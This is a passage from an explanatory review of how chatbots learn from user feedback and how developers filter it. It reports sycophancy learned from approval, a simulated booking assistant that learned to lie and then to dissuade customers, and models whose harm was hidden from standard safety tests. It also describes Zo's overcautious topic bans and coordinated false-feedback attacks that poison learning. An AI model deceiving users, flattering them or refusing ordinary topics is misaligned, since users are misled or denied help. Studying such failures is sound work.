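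Developers could easily miss it as well. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. An average satisfaction score would hide it too. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. If GPT-4o had behaved this way towards them in particular, its average rating would barely have changed, though there is no evidence that it did.

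To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This had little effect in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also tried having another model discard harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but when the booking assistant could no longer gain from lying, it learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

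The researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour and designed simulated users who would reward it. They concede that one setting, in which users were deciding whether to try something risky such as smoking, was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore don't measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. They do show that if a small group does, a model can learn to identify that group without being instructed to. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained models from another family, the largest with 27 billion weights.

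### What real users approve of

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later partly filled this gap by having 800 real people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that did not. The endorsed group rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore have favoured the version that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

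People stated these intentions just after a conversation, so they don't show how many apologies people failed to make. But the finding has held up in further testing. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It also reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. A language model flagged those in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

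Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief with Claude's help. They were well below average where users had acted on its advice in ways they often regretted, such as by sending a message it had drafted. Ratings can therefore reflect harm, but mainly after the user has noticed it. The data cannot show how the same people would have rated a better reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

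Meta has trained a chatbot on its real users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict whether a user of Meta AI would mark a reply with a heart. They used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the increase was roughly 280 hearts per million replies.

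Training the chatbot to earn hearts from users lowered its helpfulness score by 16% and also lowered its safety score. Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the chatbot began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye at every turn. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness, without the obvious repetition.

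GPT-4o had come to prolong conversations too much, while Meta's chatbot ended them too readily. Each company's users had shown approval in a different way, and each model learned the behavior that tended to accompany that approval.

### How much of sycophancy comes from approval?

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve people's well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure that comes from rewarding affirmation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and later preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

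Three tests measured whether each copy dropped a correct answer when a user objected, adopted the user's opinions, and was too gentle with people who asked for personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the copy from before preference training was already at least 92% as sycophantic as the copy from after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In some cases it reduced sycophancy. Tülu 3, for example, gave up correct answers 50.9% of the time before preference training and 45.1% of the time after it.

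This is good evidence that most sycophancy doesn't begin with approval, at least in models of this size. It doesn't show that the GPT-4o update was harmless, because none of these models was later trained on ratings from its own users. GPT-4o was already a finished product when OpenAI added that signal, and it then became noticeably more sycophantic. A model may get most of its sycophancy from the examples it imitates, and its users' approval may later add to it. A developer who never lets a chatbot learn from users will still have to deal with the sycophancy it picks up from those examples.

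The kind of approval also matters. *Who's in Charge?* tests a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, choosing the replies this program scored highest didn't make such behaviour much more or less common. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had favoured that behaviour. A signal that combines approval with other standards therefore seems safer than approval alone, though it gave little protection in this test.

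### Thanks for failing

Well-meaning users can also teach a system to fail by being polite about its failures. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how this develops over time in 127 simulated runs, some a year long. In each run, a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge (whatever decides what the model should learn) picked the attempts that seemed good, and the model trained on them overnight.

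Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 requests it never practised. The model first scored about 13 out of 100. The table shows the average scores after two weeks under different judges, usually over five runs each.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
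|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | Plain-spoken | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | Plain-spoken | 42 |
| The model's own opinion of its work | Plain-spoken | 27 |
| The model's own opinion, after hearing the user | Plain-spoken | 23 |
| Nothing (no learning) | Plain-spoken | 14 |
| Frozen judge, first version | Plain-spoken | 40 |
| Frozen judge, second version | Often polite or vague | 23 |
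| Frozen judge, third version | Often polite or vague | 45 |

The first row shows that nightly training works well when the judge has the correct answers, which a deployed system rarely has. Models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then got worse. In the year-long runs, a model that judged itself after receiving the user's input peaked at 52 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate model that reads users' reactions. This judge does not change during a run, so it doesn't get worse when the learning model does. The judge sees the user's request and reaction but never the learning model's work. The first version did fairly well with users who said plainly whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp then introduced users who behaved more like people, and some of these users thanked the model warmly for trying and gave up.

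Three of the five runs with the second version collapsed after the first night. In one, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on its own failure. Each of the collapsed runs had learned from one to three polite reactions like this. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, because a model that has learned to fail fails more often, which leads to more polite reactions to failure. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

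The third version first checks whether the user has clearly judged the result, and the model learns nothing if not. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. After two weeks, four of its five runs performed almost as well as the best possible judge, while the fifth collapsed after misclassifying a single give-up. But the stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for a judge given the truth. By day 60 the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons had been correct, and Kongsilp does not know why.

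Even a judge that reads people perfectly can't learn from them what they don't know. Kongsilp showed this with τ²-bench, a test in which the model acts as a customer service agent and must change records in a database the customer never sees. The customers' thanks were sincere and the frozen judge understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In the three runs with the larger of two models, the share of exam tasks done correctly fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. When the model learned from the true outcome instead, the share still fell, to 13%, perhaps because most of those lessons came from airline bookings and the model got worse at other work. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between 4% and 13%. On the airline tasks alone, the model scored 2% after learning from the judge's choices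 and 35% after learning from the true outcome.

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. This figure exaggerates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all the models started at about the same level. In seven of 20 runs with a frozen judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with a score of 3 or less. Twelve of the other 13 ended with a score of at least 28, and in the remaining one the model never learned anything.

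These results come from very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and from users simulated by other programs. Kongsilp designed the shopping users and built the third judge after seeing how they had fooled the second. The models also learned a narrow skill in the shop, mostly to complete a purchase rather than run out of steps. A frozen judge accepted at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could dominate the training. If a company trained a model on millions of conversations, one failure that a user had thanked it for would hardly affect the model.

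More data would not solve the whole problem, though. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large collection, but politeness consistently makes feedback too positive. If most customers thank an agent for a booking that never went through, training on a million such conversations will teach the wrong lesson more reliably than training on ten. It helps if users can check the result, as programmers usually can. Programmers also have little reason to accept bad code just to be polite. When Jackson and colleagues trained Cursor's coding model on real programmers' reactions, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

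### Harm from harmless tasks

In all these cases, somebody's approval made a bad reply look good. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that a system can become less safe even without mistaken approval. They studied agents that learn only through a memory of past tasks. After gaining experience only from harmless tasks, the agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests.

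The researchers attribute this to the notes' content. The notes describe how to complete a task but not when to refuse one, so an agent with many of them becomes more likely to act. Longer instructions without the notes had little effect. Notes about refusing harmful tasks made the agents safer but also made them refuse too often. A developer who checked the original notes one by one would have found nothing to remove, because the agent had been right to do each task they described.

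## How can a system be kept from learning the wrong things?

Many harmful lessons are wrong in themselves, unlike notes from harmless tasks, so a developer can try to keep them out. To do so, the developer has to find them among thousands or millions of unread messages, usually without knowing the right answers. Developers can examine the messages or the people who send them, ask other users for a second opinion, or prevent users from changing most of the system.

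### Bad examples and bad teachers

The simplest method is to remove bad examples before training. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can discard messages it labels as abuse or nonsense, but it only recognises what its developers trained it to recognise. The false claim that cooked rice keeps for two weeks is polite and grammatical, so a classifier trained to detect abuse lets it through. Dishonest ratings are even harder to filter out, because a thumbs up from someone who wants to corrupt the chatbot looks the same as an honest one.

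A developer can have someone correct a bad reply instead of deleting it. *CAiRE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot from Hong Kong that was trained to respond with empathy. More than 500 people used it in its first week online. When a user asked whether it would kill a human, it could answer "yes, I want!" Users could press one button to report an unethical exchange and another to type a better reply. The researchers trained the chatbot on these rewritten replies and observed far fewer unethical exchanges, though they give no figures. A rewritten reply shows a model what to say as well as what to avoid. But an edit button also lets any user dictate a reply, much as Tay's repeat function did, and training on that reply makes its effect last. Lin and colleagues describe no check on what users typed.

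In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues trained one model to judge whether users were satisfied with replies they hadn't rated, and another to turn bad replies into good ones. The method used users' written comments as well as their ratings. Adding the corrected replies to the training data improved the chatbot. No user dictates a reply directly, but any systematic error in the correcting model goes into the training data.

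One false rating is hard to spot, but a user who gives many of them leaves a pattern. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju et al., 2022) used such patterns to separate "helpers" from "trolls". Its system had to learn to tell safe messages from toxic ones using labels from simulated users, some of whom gave false labels.

To detect the liars, the researchers divided the labelled messages into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part it had not seen. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every message. If user $u$ supplied $n_u$ labels, and $m_u$ of them differ from the predictions, the user's rate of disagreement is

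$$d_u = \frac{m_u}{n_u}$$

In the version that Meta later used, the developer removes all of a user's labels if $d_u$ exceeds a chosen threshold. In other versions, the developer assesses each label separately, or reverses suspicious labels instead of deleting them. Methods that used a user's whole record generally worked best.

When half the users were trolls, a classifier trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31%. The best filter reduced it to 12%, compared with 8% for an ideal filter, so it eliminated about four fifths of the avoidable errors. That filter also discarded some helpers, and the filters failed against one type of simulated user, the "gaslight" troll.

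A user who lies selectively can defeat any method that relies on users' records. Suppose someone rates 90 ordinary replies honestly and lies about ten that mention a particular politician. They would disagree with the classifier on only about a tenth of the ratings, possibly less often than a careless but honest user does. A disagreement threshold low enough to exclude the liar would then exclude the careless user too, while a higher one would let the liar influence what the system learns about that politician.

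### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Meta applied these methods to a chatbot with real users. It released BlenderBot 3, a language model with 175 billion weights, as a public research demonstration on 5 August 2022. The chatbot could search the internet and store notes in a long-term memory. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* said the chatbot would learn "from organic interactions with all kinds of people", although only adults in the United States could take part. Users had to accept terms that let Meta release selected conversations for research, but they could use a checkbox to withhold a conversation. A banner warned them that the model had faults.

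Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that BlenderBot 3 began making offensive remarks almost as soon as it went online, and that Meta defended launching it. Users had probably not taught it these remarks, since Meta trained on their conversations later.

Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate", and add a comment. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks. About 31% of users rated at least one reply, but users liked only 2.3% of the chatbot's replies and disliked 2.2%.

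The researchers called a conversation adversarial if BlenderBot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this definition. They admit that the threshold is rather arbitrary. It is also low, since a single flagged message was enough in any conversation of fewer than 20 messages. Some users in these conversations were attacking the chatbot, and others may have sworn once or discussed a sensitive subject.

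Paid annotators then judged about 13,000 messages, with three people voting on each. They rated the users' messages worse than the chatbot's, even in standard conversations.

| Annotators' verdict | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages: good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot's replies: good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Users' messages: inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
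| Chatbot's replies: inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The comparison is biased towards the chatbot, because a filter had already replaced the chatbot replies it recognised as unsafe, while users' messages were unfiltered. Annotators also marked users down for ignoring the chatbot's last message, which is not really misconduct towards a machine. Still, these figures are a good reason not to train a chatbot to imitate its users. When Xu and colleagues trained a version with 3 billion weights this way, an automatic measure of reply quality fell from 82.9% to 79.0%.

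Users' ratings were more reliable than their messages would suggest. Annotators approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked and 82.5% of those that nobody had rated. Liked replies were somewhat better even in adversarial conversations, where annotators approved of 80.9% of them and 76.6% of unrated ones. A person may insult a chatbot and still rate it honestly, so a developer who discards everything from rude users loses some useful ratings. Complaints were less reliable, as annotators thought that 53.2% of the replies users had marked as nonsensical were good.

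The setting also affected how people behaved. A small trial that Meta advertised before the launch had far fewer adversarial conversations. After the launch and the press coverage, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues also mention an earlier role-playing game that scored players for staying in character, where most players behaved well. A developer can therefore reduce the number of trolls by choosing where and how to deploy a chatbot, before filtering any data.

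### What Meta's model learned

Users rated only a small share of the replies, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a reply good. Trained on 94,428 user ratings, the model was right on 80.7% of test replies. Removing users with high rates of disagreement, by Ju and colleagues' method, raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 labels from the paid annotators reached 88.8%, and adding the cleaned user ratings raised that to only 89.2%.

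Users' ratings look almost worthless in these results partly because the test measured how well the program predicted annotators' opinions, which favoured a program trained on those opinions. In a further test with the smaller chatbot, the researchers used the reward models to label the chatbot's old replies and trained it on the labels. The chatbot scored 89.5% on the automatic measure with a reward model based only on users' ratings, and 90.4% with one that had also learned from annotators and safety data. Training directly on the few replies that users had rated gave only 85.1%, so most of the benefit came from extending users' judgements to unrated replies.

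The training made good replies more likely and made each word in a bad reply less likely relative to an alternative the model might have used. The researchers then had the improved model write new replies, labelled those as well, and trained it again.

For the full-size model, they accepted a label only when the reward model was more than 80% certain that a reply was good or bad. This reduces the number of wrong labels but also leaves fewer examples to learn from, which was the problem with the strictest frozen judge in Kongsilp's simulated shop. A reward model can also be wrong with high confidence, particularly about language that appeared only in bad examples in its training data.

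Meta produced BlenderBot 3x after three rounds of training. In 213 conversations that the researchers chose because they seemed safe, annotators rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Users of the public demonstration liked 3.47% of the new model's replies and 2.12% of the old one's, and they complained less overall. However, their complaints about nonsense rose from 0.38% to 0.52% of replies, while the annotators found less nonsense. There were too few of these complaints to show whether the users or the annotators were right.

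Learning from good and bad replies did not make the model safer in hostile conversations. In the most adversarial ones, the smaller model's share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then trained it to answer unsafe messages by suggesting a change of subject. This raised the share to 99.4%, but the model began changing the subject constantly, and its general quality score dropped from 90.4% to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the wording and adding examples of safe conversations in which changing the subject was the wrong response. The share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations was then 99.6%, and the quality score returned to 90.4%.

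BlenderBot 3x is the newest BlenderBot listed among the projects of ParlAI, the research platform Meta used to develop the series. Meta released about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback from the demonstration for other researchers to study. It has since turned to other chatbots, including the Meta AI assistant that learned to say goodbye too often, and its current models belong to the Muse family.

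### Asking other people

Ju and colleagues' filter depends on most users being honest. Its classifier learns from the same labels that it later checks, so if most users tell the same lie, it learns the lie and the honest users get the bad records. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, points out that a coordinated attack could overwhelm the filter this way. The developer also needs a set of labels they already trust to set the threshold.

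Another approach is to ask several people about the same lesson, as Liu and Mazumder proposed with their buffer. They don't specify what happens if somebody rejects a lesson before the required number of users, $K$, have confirmed it. Suppose 10% of users believe a false claim and $K$ is 3. If one rejection is enough to discard the claim, the chatbot accepts it only when the first three people asked all believe it, and the probability of that is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. If rejections don't count, the chatbot accepts the claim once it has found three believers, which takes about 30 users on average. Counting rejections keeps out far more false claims, but it also keeps out true claims that only 10% of users know.

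Liu and Mazumder accept that a chatbot will still learn some wrong facts, and treat correcting them later as a separate problem. They also warn that users could give false feedback to make a chatbot unlearn something correct. Their remedy also takes users' time, because the chatbot has to interrupt people to ask about what others have told it.

Ilagan borrows a better way of counting votes from automated essay grading, where some human graders are stricter than others. Several users label each message, and a statistical model estimates how each user tends to label by comparing the answers of users who saw the same messages. It then weighs every vote by what that user's votes usually mean. For one message, the odds that it is safe are

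$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \prod_j \frac{P(v_j \mid \text{safe})}{P(v_j \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

where $v_j$ is the vote of user $j$. If a helper is right 95% of the time, a vote of "safe" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. If a troll lies 95% of the time, the same vote divides the odds by 19, so this troll is exactly as informative as the helper once the model has recognised the pattern. A troll who answers almost at random barely changes the odds.

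Ilagan tested this method with 200 messages and 50 simulated users. When 90% of the users were trolls who almost always lied, it remained highly accurate and always did better than a simple majority vote. When 90% were trolls who answered mostly at random, it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare it directly with Ju and colleagues' filter.

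The method can divide messages into two groups, but the votes alone don't show which group is safe. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is, because a decent chatbot should produce safe replies more than half the time. This could be false for a small batch of messages or for a chatbot that has already gone wrong. Ilagan writes that "trust has to be put somewhere," and puts it in the chatbot, whereas Ju and colleagues' filter relies on the majority of users.

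Each user in Ilagan's experiment labelled about 20 messages, roughly five times as many as Ju and colleagues' method requires. Asking for second opinions also means showing people messages from other users' conversations, which may be private.

### A fixed core with room to learn

Developers can also limit how much of a system users can change. Meta retrained BlenderBot's safety classifier on annotated conversations from the demonstration, and it became far better at recognising the kinds of unsafe messages it had missed there. But its score on one older set of adversarial messages fell from 86.2 to 78.7 out of 100. *LiSA* avoids this kind of damage by leaving a guardrail's weights unchanged and giving it written rules based on users' corrections.

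Overnight, a larger language model turns the day's reports into up to three broad rules, and the system merges them with similar older rules. One such rule allows professionals in confidential roles to share information that is already public. The system also looks for groups of similar cases with conflicting reports, some for allowing the request and some for refusing it, and adds local rules that describe the difference. For example, a local rule might allow mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture unless the lecture was at a fringe event. The next day, the guardrail receives any relevant rules with each request. If there are none, it decides as it did before.

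A broad rule takes effect once its confidence reaches a threshold. If $s$ reports support the rule and $c$ contradict it, its confidence is the 5% quantile of a Beta distribution:

$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)\big)$$

This is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. Given these reports and no prior opinion, there is a 5% chance that the rule's true accuracy is lower than the estimate. The default threshold is 0.55. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, where $s$ is the number of supporting reports. This gives 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs five supporting reports if nobody contradicts it, and about seven if there is one contradiction.

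The researchers tested *LiSA* on two collections of privacy decisions and one of harmful requests to agents. The table shows average F1 scores with a small Gemini model as the guardrail. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a guardrail allows what it should refuse or refuses what it should allow.

| What the guardrail learned from | All reports correct | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
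| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules, used at once | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| *LiSA*'s broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.917 |

In *LiSA*, broad rules were more useful than a store of past cases when reports were correct, but one false report could become a rule that affected many later decisions. The confidence threshold limited the effect of false reports. Without it, the score was almost unchanged when all reports were correct, at 0.959, but dropped to 0.854 when a fifth were reversed.

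Random false reports are easier to withstand than coordinated ones. The researchers reversed reports at random, so the false ones were unlikely to agree about any particular subject. Five people who coordinated their reports could meet the threshold for a harmful rule if nobody contradicted them. *LiSA* makes this easier because it initially counts every report that day that calls for the same verdict as support for a new broad rule, even reports about other subjects. Local rules, which contributed most of *LiSA*'s advantage over broad rules alone, have no threshold. Two reports on similar cases, one for permission and one for refusal, are enough to create them.

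The experiments simulated up to ten days of use, all in English. The guardrail received a correction for every mistake, whereas real users would miss many. Still, the design limits the damage from a bad lesson because an operator can read a rule and delete it, but the guardrail cannot learn anything its fixed core cannot apply.

### Mistaking a minority for trolls

A filter that relies on agreement among users removes people who disagree without checking why. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users believe that cooked rice keeps for two weeks. A food scientist gives a thumbs down to a reply that repeats this, but a classifier trained on everyone else's ratings predicts a thumbs up. A filter that evaluates each rating separately removes her correct rating. A filter that evaluates each user's whole record may keep her if her ratings of recipes and holiday plans match other users' ratings. But if she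 asks mostly about food safety, the filter treats her as a troll and removes her ratings, even though she is the user most qualified to correct the chatbot.

People who speak differently from the majority face a similar problem even when no fact is in dispute. A woman who writes in a regional dialect might rate 20 replies. Eight of them are in her dialect, and she gives each a thumbs up. The classifier has learned from other users that such replies are nonsense, so it predicts a thumbs down each time. She also disagrees with it about one of the other twelve, as any user might. In total, she disagrees with the classifier on 9 of the 20 replies, or 45%. A troll who lies about nearly half of the replies has the same rate, so any threshold strict enough to exclude the troll also excludes her.

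The effect can grow. Once the filter has removed the dialect speakers' ratings, the next classifier learns from fewer of them, and its predictions match the remaining speakers' ratings less often. Meanwhile, the chatbot gets worse at their dialect, some of them stop using it, and those who stay have less influence on what it learns.

BlenderBot 3x had further rules that could have disadvantaged such speakers. For the final model, Meta discarded examples of good replies from users who had written something unsafe, but kept examples of bad ones. If the safety classifier mistook friendly slang for abuse, the model would have learned only what not to say from these users' conversations. Paid annotators might not have noticed the mistake. If one annotator in ten knows a dialect, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators know it is only 2.8%, so annotators who don't know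 it would nearly always have the majority of votes.

Nobody knows how large this effect is. Ju and colleagues found that their filters discard some helpers, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues report who those helpers were or what they disagreed about. The accuracy figures for BlenderBot's reward model don't measure it either, because the test excluded replies on which the three annotators disagreed, and those are the replies where a filter would be most likely to silence a minority.

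Ilagan's method could go further than excluding dissenters, because it treats people who consistently contradict the consensus as reliable liars and counts their votes in reverse. If the dialect speaker labelled mostly messages in her dialect, the method would count her "harmless" labels as evidence that the messages were offensive. If she labelled a broad mixture, the model would probably classify her as a helper, but the other voters would still outnumber her on the messages that mattered to her.

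*LiSA* handles disagreement more carefully: when similar cases receive opposite verdicts, it keeps both and looks for a difference between them. This works if the case descriptions include the difference, such as the kind of lecture a friend attended. If the cases differ only in who was speaking, and the descriptions omit that, no local rule can express the difference.

A developer could calculate disagreement separately for each subject and look for users who disagree with the majority on one subject but agree with it on the rest. That would pick out the food scientist and the dialect speaker, but also the members of an organised campaign who behave normally except when a certain politician comes up. Both groups are consistent, agree among themselves and contradict the majority, so the developer cannot tell them apart by their ratings alone.

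To tell them apart, someone has to look at what the dissenters are saying. For the rice, a developer can consult food safety guidance instead of counting votes. For the dialect, the developer can ask its speakers to review a sample of the discarded ratings, and delayed activation would give them time to do so before the lesson reached users. Some lessons also don't need to reach everyone. If a chatbot stores a person's way of speaking in a memory used only for her, it can answer in her dialect without the majority's approval. But other speakers of the dialect would each have to teach the chatbot again.

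## How can people be shielded from outputs, and what does it cost?

Suppose that, despite such precautions, a chatbot wrongly learns that cooked rice keeps for two weeks. Its developer can still stop the claim from misleading people. An output filter could block the reply if it checks food advice as well as abuse. The developer could make the chatbot avoid the topic of food safety, or train the model to refuse such questions. A person could check each reply before the user gets it, or the developer could warn users that the chatbot makes mistakes. The developer could also limit who may use the chatbot, which protects only the people it excludes.

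Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, studied 52 incidents in which a chatbot's output caused harm or could have. They sort the countermeasures by when each one acts, from the arrival of a user's message to the display of the reply. They compare each measure to a slice of Swiss cheese, because each has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Adding a measure therefore helps only if it catches harmful replies that the others miss. If a filter and a human reviewer both look only for abuse, a reply that is harmful but not abusive will get past both.

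### What can a filter tell from the reply alone?

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a chatbot can fail. In the "instigator" or "Tay" effect, it produces harmful content itself. In the "yea-sayer" or "ELIZA" effect, named after an early chatbot, it agrees with something harmful the user has said or otherwise responds badly to it. In the "impostor" effect, it gives unsafe advice on matters such as medicine, as if it were a qualified source.

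A filter can often catch the first failure from the reply alone, since a tweet praising Hitler is offensive whatever came before it. But the audience can also matter. A chatbot called Alana once read out a news article stating that "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is a problem only if a child is listening.

To judge a chatbot's agreement properly, a filter has to check the reply together with the user's message, because "I agree with you!" is harmless or vile depending on what it answers. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(".

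A filter usually also needs the conversation to recognise bad advice. In an exchange that Dinan and colleagues cite, a study participant told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that drinking was safe until then, although the combination can kill. A filter that received only Siri's reply would have no reason to block it. A filter could recognise some bad advice without the conversation, such as a statement that opioids and alcohol mix well, but it would need medical knowledge.

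*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) found that training a classifier on real attacks improved its recognition of offensive messages far more than showing it the preceding conversation did. The researchers paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and trained a classifier on about 5,000 of the resulting conversations. It achieved an F1 score of 80.8 out of 100 when it received the preceding conversation, while a version that received only the latest message scored 78.3. Classifiers that had not trained on such attacks scored about 61.

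This result does not apply to bad advice, which the classifier was not built to detect. An abuse classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the messages in a separate set of conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medicine and sex. Most of those messages were probably not abusive, so a developer who wants to steer a chatbot away from medical advice needs a different detector. Xu and colleagues built one for sensitive topics, and it found 71% of the messages about medical advice.

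### Zo and its forbidden subjects

Microsoft kept Zo, Tay's successor, running until 2019. It gave Zo the persona of a teenage girl and aimed it at teenagers. To avoid another scandal, Microsoft programmed it not to discuss politics or religion.

Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes a journalist's on-and-off conversations with Zo over more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed her mention of a bar mitzvah, but it chatted normally about going to church on Sunday. If she kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

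Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo "from exploitation". The rules may have protected Zo from trolls, and Microsoft from bad publicity, but they hurt the teenagers Zo was supposed to befriend. After the journalist asked about the problem, Zo reacted less harshly to a few words. Microsoft declined to explain why bar mitzvahs had been a problem.

The rules also let through remarks they should have stopped. In its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter in 2017, Zo called the Quran "very violent", although he had asked about healthcare. When he sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo commented on bin Laden's capture. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had acted to prevent them. It had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so these remarks cannot simply be blamed on trolls.

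Zo therefore turned away harmless messages and also produced offensive ones. This may be because its rules responded mainly to words in users' messages. A question about healthcare contains no forbidden word, so they would not have stopped Zo from bringing up the Quran in its reply. Microsoft has not published enough about Zo to confirm this.

Word lists were a common defence at the time. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, report that many developers of Twitter chatbots could not believe Microsoft had launched Tay without one. They examine a public list called wordfilter, which rejects a tweet if any part of any word matches an entry. One entry is a slur that forms the first four letters of "Pakistan", so the filter also rejects tweets that name the country. The list's creator said he was willing to lose a few such words to miss fewer slurs.

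Schlesinger and colleagues object that a chatbot that cannot mention Pakistan treats its people and their descendants abroad as if they did not exist. Racist talk is only a small part of talk about race, which also includes family history, dialect, and parents explaining to their children what it means to be a person of color in America. People for whom race is an ordinary subject run into the block much more often than others. The researchers also argue that deleting words does not remove racism, since people can express it without them. They would rather train chatbots on many kinds of respectful conversation about race.

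Their criticism is strongest against lists that ignore context, and Zo's replies support it. It does not rule out blocking the worst slurs, which few users would miss. Their alternative, collecting good conversations and training on them, also takes much longer than adding a word to a list, which a developer can do within minutes of discovering a problem.

Avoiding a topic blocks safe answers along with harmful ones, even when the detector works perfectly. In *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) point out that a chatbot which never discusses medicine also withholds the safe, general advice found on any public health website. Such a chatbot would refuse to tell people that cooked rice keeps for a few days at most.

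### Do safer chatbots please people less?

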